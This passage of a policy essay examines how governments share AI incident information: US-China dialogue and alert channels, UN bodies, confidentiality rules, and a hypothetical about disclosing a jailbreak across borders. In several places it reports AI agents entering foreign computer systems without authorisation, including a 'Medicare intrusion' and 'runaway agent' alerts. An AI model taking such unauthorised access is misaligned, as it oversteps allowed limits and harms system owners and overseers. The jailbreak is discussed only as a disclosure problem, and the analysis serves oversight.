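China and the United States have instead held high-level talks between governments. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The first session under the new arrangement took place that September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. The two countries had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024.

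After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version describes an AI dialogue, an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". SI is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two texts probably mean the same thing. Neither defines an incident, so the governments would have no common definition to consult if they disagreed about whether to send an alert.

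On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned a direct channel for serious incidents.

The public results of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November were less substantial. Bessent reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. In Xinhua's account, relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Back in Washington, Trump announced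 that the two countries would "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The dialogue was due to meet again on the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"), an article from the Taiwanese news group UDN. Neither government appears to have announced that the session took place. They may have deliberately kept it secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was held or cancelled.

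### Triggers, contacts and trust

The day before the Shenzhen summit opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the two sides would need designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents.

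Analysts disagree about which incidents should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, suggested to VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country could do so. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare intrusion, which did little damage, would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold brings earlier warnings but requires each government to disclose more incidents to a rival, so the two sides will probably start with something closer to Chan's.

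A government can only share information about incidents it knows of. Triolo thinks the United States and China first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion four weeks after recording it, and an incident channel between Washington and Beijing could not have sped that up if Washington had not known about the intrusion either. California now requires some reports, and since November 2025 Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Neither rule covers every case in which an AI agent enters a foreign system.

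In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, though others may have arrangements that they keep private. The report's contributors, who include Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent as well as British and French organisations, recommend coordinated incident reporting across borders. This suggests that Chinese and European experts see the problem in similar terms.

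Earlier communication lines between Washington and Beijing have a patchy record. According to the Straits Times, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary, which better equipment would not have prevented.

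Triolo expects an incident channel to remain useful in tense periods, but thinks its durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An American alert about a runaway agent would reveal which company lost control and perhaps which defences failed. Beijing might keep that information for its security services, leak it to embarrass the company, or use it in an argument about chip exports. The last is a real possibility because Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who chair the dialogue, also lead the trade negotiations. Chinese officials also have reason to hesitate. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models, and an honest report about one of those firms might become evidence against it.

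Sun argues that the channel only requires both countries to admit they are vulnerable to the same accidents, not to have strategic trust. That is a good argument for setting up the channel, and it doesn't conflict with Triolo's argument, which concerns whether anyone will still use the channel after the first leak.

Companies are also missing, which Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, called a key gap. OpenAI's engineers knew more about the Medicare intrusion than any government did, and a diplomat relaying their account to Beijing could not answer technical questions. Triolo suggests adding technical staff at each end, perhaps from existing AI institutes.

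### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations reaches far more countries than the network or the US-China channel. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. American experts can still sit on the panel, but without their government's support.

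The panel's task is to assess existing research and write a yearly summary report that informs policy without prescribing it. Its members therefore work mainly from public evidence and need confidentiality less than an institute that tests unreleased models. The Assembly's resolution sets no rules for how they should treat information given to them in confidence. A company that wanted to show the panel a failed test would have to rely on the members' discretion. Members who wanted to cite the test in the report would have to persuade the company to publish it. The panel can therefore miss the most recent dangers, which companies have not yet written about.

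The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments that is also open to companies, academics and civil society groups. The Assembly planned the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It asked for open and transparent discussion, and the two co-chairs write a summary. Delegates speak for their governments, often with journalists listening, so they are unlikely to volunteer a weakness. The Dialogue's strength is that states without an AI institute can take part, including those whose hospitals and banks run the same models as other countries' do.

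### How they compare

The table sets out the protections that each body's members have made public. "None public" does not rule out a private arrangement.

| Protection | Evaluation network | US-China channel and dialogue | UN scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | No public rule. Published summaries leave out speakers' names. | None public | Members' names are public. No public rule on who said what. | Delegates speak openly for their states. |
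| Onward sharing | "As appropriate" | None public | None public | No limit on what delegates say in open session |
| Use | None public | None public | None public | None |
| Penalties | None public | None public | None public | None |
| Legal shield | National laws only | None public | Members probably have UN immunity for their work. | Depends on the delegate's status and the host country |
| Override | None public | None public | None public | Not needed for open sessions |
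| Publication | Guidance, findings of joint tests, summaries of meetings | Separate national statements | Yearly report | Co-chairs' summary |

The row for use restrictions matters most to a company, and it is empty. All the bodies in the table bring together governments that can regulate developers, tax them or bar them from a market, and none has publicly promised to keep a failure disclosed in confidence out of such decisions. The UN panel has the strongest legal protection, although its members handle the least sensitive material. Their immunity would not help a company if one of them repeated its secret.

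None of the bodies has published a clause setting out when confidentiality can be overridden. If a developer refused to fix a flaw disclosed in confidence, an institute in the network would therefore have no agreed procedure for warning the others.

### Where the institute could take its jailbreak

Suppose the institute in the running example is British, and it found the jailbreak in an unreleased American model before discovering that it also works on French and Chinese models.

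The institute could safely send every member of the evaluation network a general warning that omits the method. It should assume that the AI Office will read the warning and may start asking companies questions, and it should tell the American developer so beforehand. The method itself needs more care, so the institute could send it directly to the French developer's safety team, or to the French institute under a written agreement that forbids other uses. Sending it to all ten members would expose it to ten governments' disclosure rules and ten interpretations of "appropriate", with little benefit, since most members have no affected developer at home. The institute does not need to name the American model in any of these messages.

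The Chinese developers are harder to reach. Britain has no seat in the US-China channel, so the institute would have to ask Washington to pass the message on and would lose control over its wording and timing. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each side to warn about serious incidents involving its own models. That wouldn't cover an unused jailbreak that one country finds in another's model, which is a near miss at most. Officials could interpret the channel's purpose more broadly, but probably not in its first year.

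The institute could instead write to the Chinese developers itself. It could safely tell them which of their models fail and what kind of request gets through. The developers could check this themselves, and it would reveal nothing about the American model, though it would reveal that British testers have been studying Chinese ones. Sharing the jailbreak method would be riskier. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. If the rules cover jailbreaks, which is unclear, a developer that accepted the method would have to give it to the government.

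The institute could get round this by waiting to share the method until the American and French developers have blocked the jailbreak. The method would then be much less useful against their models but still useful to Chinese engineers who have not repaired their own. In the meantime, though, people using Chinese models would stay exposed, and Beijing might suspect that someone had exploited the delay. The institute could shorten the delay by sending everyone the general warning on the first day and the method later.

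The institute should disclose at the United Nations only what it would publish. After the repairs, a panel member could cite the case in the yearly report as evidence that one safeguard design fails across developers, without naming any of them. A British delegate at the Global Dialogue could say less about the jailbreak but more about how hard it is to warn anyone, because that difficulty concerns governments and would not embarrass any company.

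### The smallest set of rules for each

The three sets of rules below are inferences from the older bodies' experience, and none of the governments concerned has proposed them. Each leaves out desirable protections that members could not agree on quickly or could not check.

Allied institutes share enough law and trust to make promises about use. They would need:

- a common label on every item, with a default that limits it to the receiving institute's own technical staff
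- a short list of permitted uses, such as testing models and repairing safeguards, with enforcement expressly excluded
- a duty to warn the sender before complying with a court or legislature that demands the item
- an end date for secrecy, tied to the model's release or the repair of the flaw
- a power to suspend a member that breaks these rules
- an independent person who can approve a public warning, without the method, if a developer misses the repair deadline
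- a yearly count of warnings sent, received and acted on

The AI Office could join on these terms only if the staff who receive warnings were separate from those who bring cases and EU law allowed the Office to ignore what it had learned. Otherwise, it could receive the general warnings and leave the methods to member states' institutes.

Rival powers can't rely on use restrictions, since neither could tell whether the other had kept its word. They are safest sending only information they could accept the other side keeping forever. They already have a precedent in the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states agreed after Chernobyl and which includes both China and the United States. It requires contact points that are always available and lists the facts a notice must contain, such as the time, place and assumed cause of the accident. Recipients may use the information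 freely unless the sender provides it in confidence.

An AI version could be about as short. Each government would name an office that answers at any hour. They would agree on a few triggers, beginning with an AI system from one country entering a computer system in the other without permission. A notice would give the time, the systems affected, whether the sender had ordered the action, whether it had stopped and when the next message would come. It would not describe the model or how it got in. Both sides would agree that sending a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility, and that neither would publish one for a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless lives were at risk. Each government can see whether the other has published a notice it sent, so it can respond to a breach by sharing less next time.

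They should also test the line. A fault that occurs at a random moment goes undetected for half the interval between tests on average, which is about 15 days with monthly tests and 12 hours with daily ones. Operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow tested it every hour. Tests don't guarantee that anyone will answer in a crisis, as the 2023 balloon case shows, but they would make it clear that an unanswered call was a refusal and not a technical fault.

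A serious objection to such notices is that a government could use them to pass off a deliberate cyberattack as an accident. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either side would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The list of affected systems helps because it tells the victim where to look and what to disconnect, which a real attacker would not want to reveal. A notice is therefore some evidence of good faith if it names systems the victim had not yet found, but very little otherwise.

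A universal forum needs the fewest secrecy rules, because nothing shared among 193 governments stays secret for long. Participants should treat everything they say there as public. Members of the scientific panel should keep declaring their interests, publish on a fixed date and refuse confidential material that they could not eventually cite. Two additions would make the forum more useful to states outside the smaller groups. The UN could keep a public list of whom to contact in each country about a dangerous AI failure, so that a ministry without an institute knows where to send a warning. Allied institutes could also promise to give every state a general version of each warning on the day they share the warning with one another, so that a bank in a country outside those groups can switch off a vulnerable model as soon as a bank in London can.
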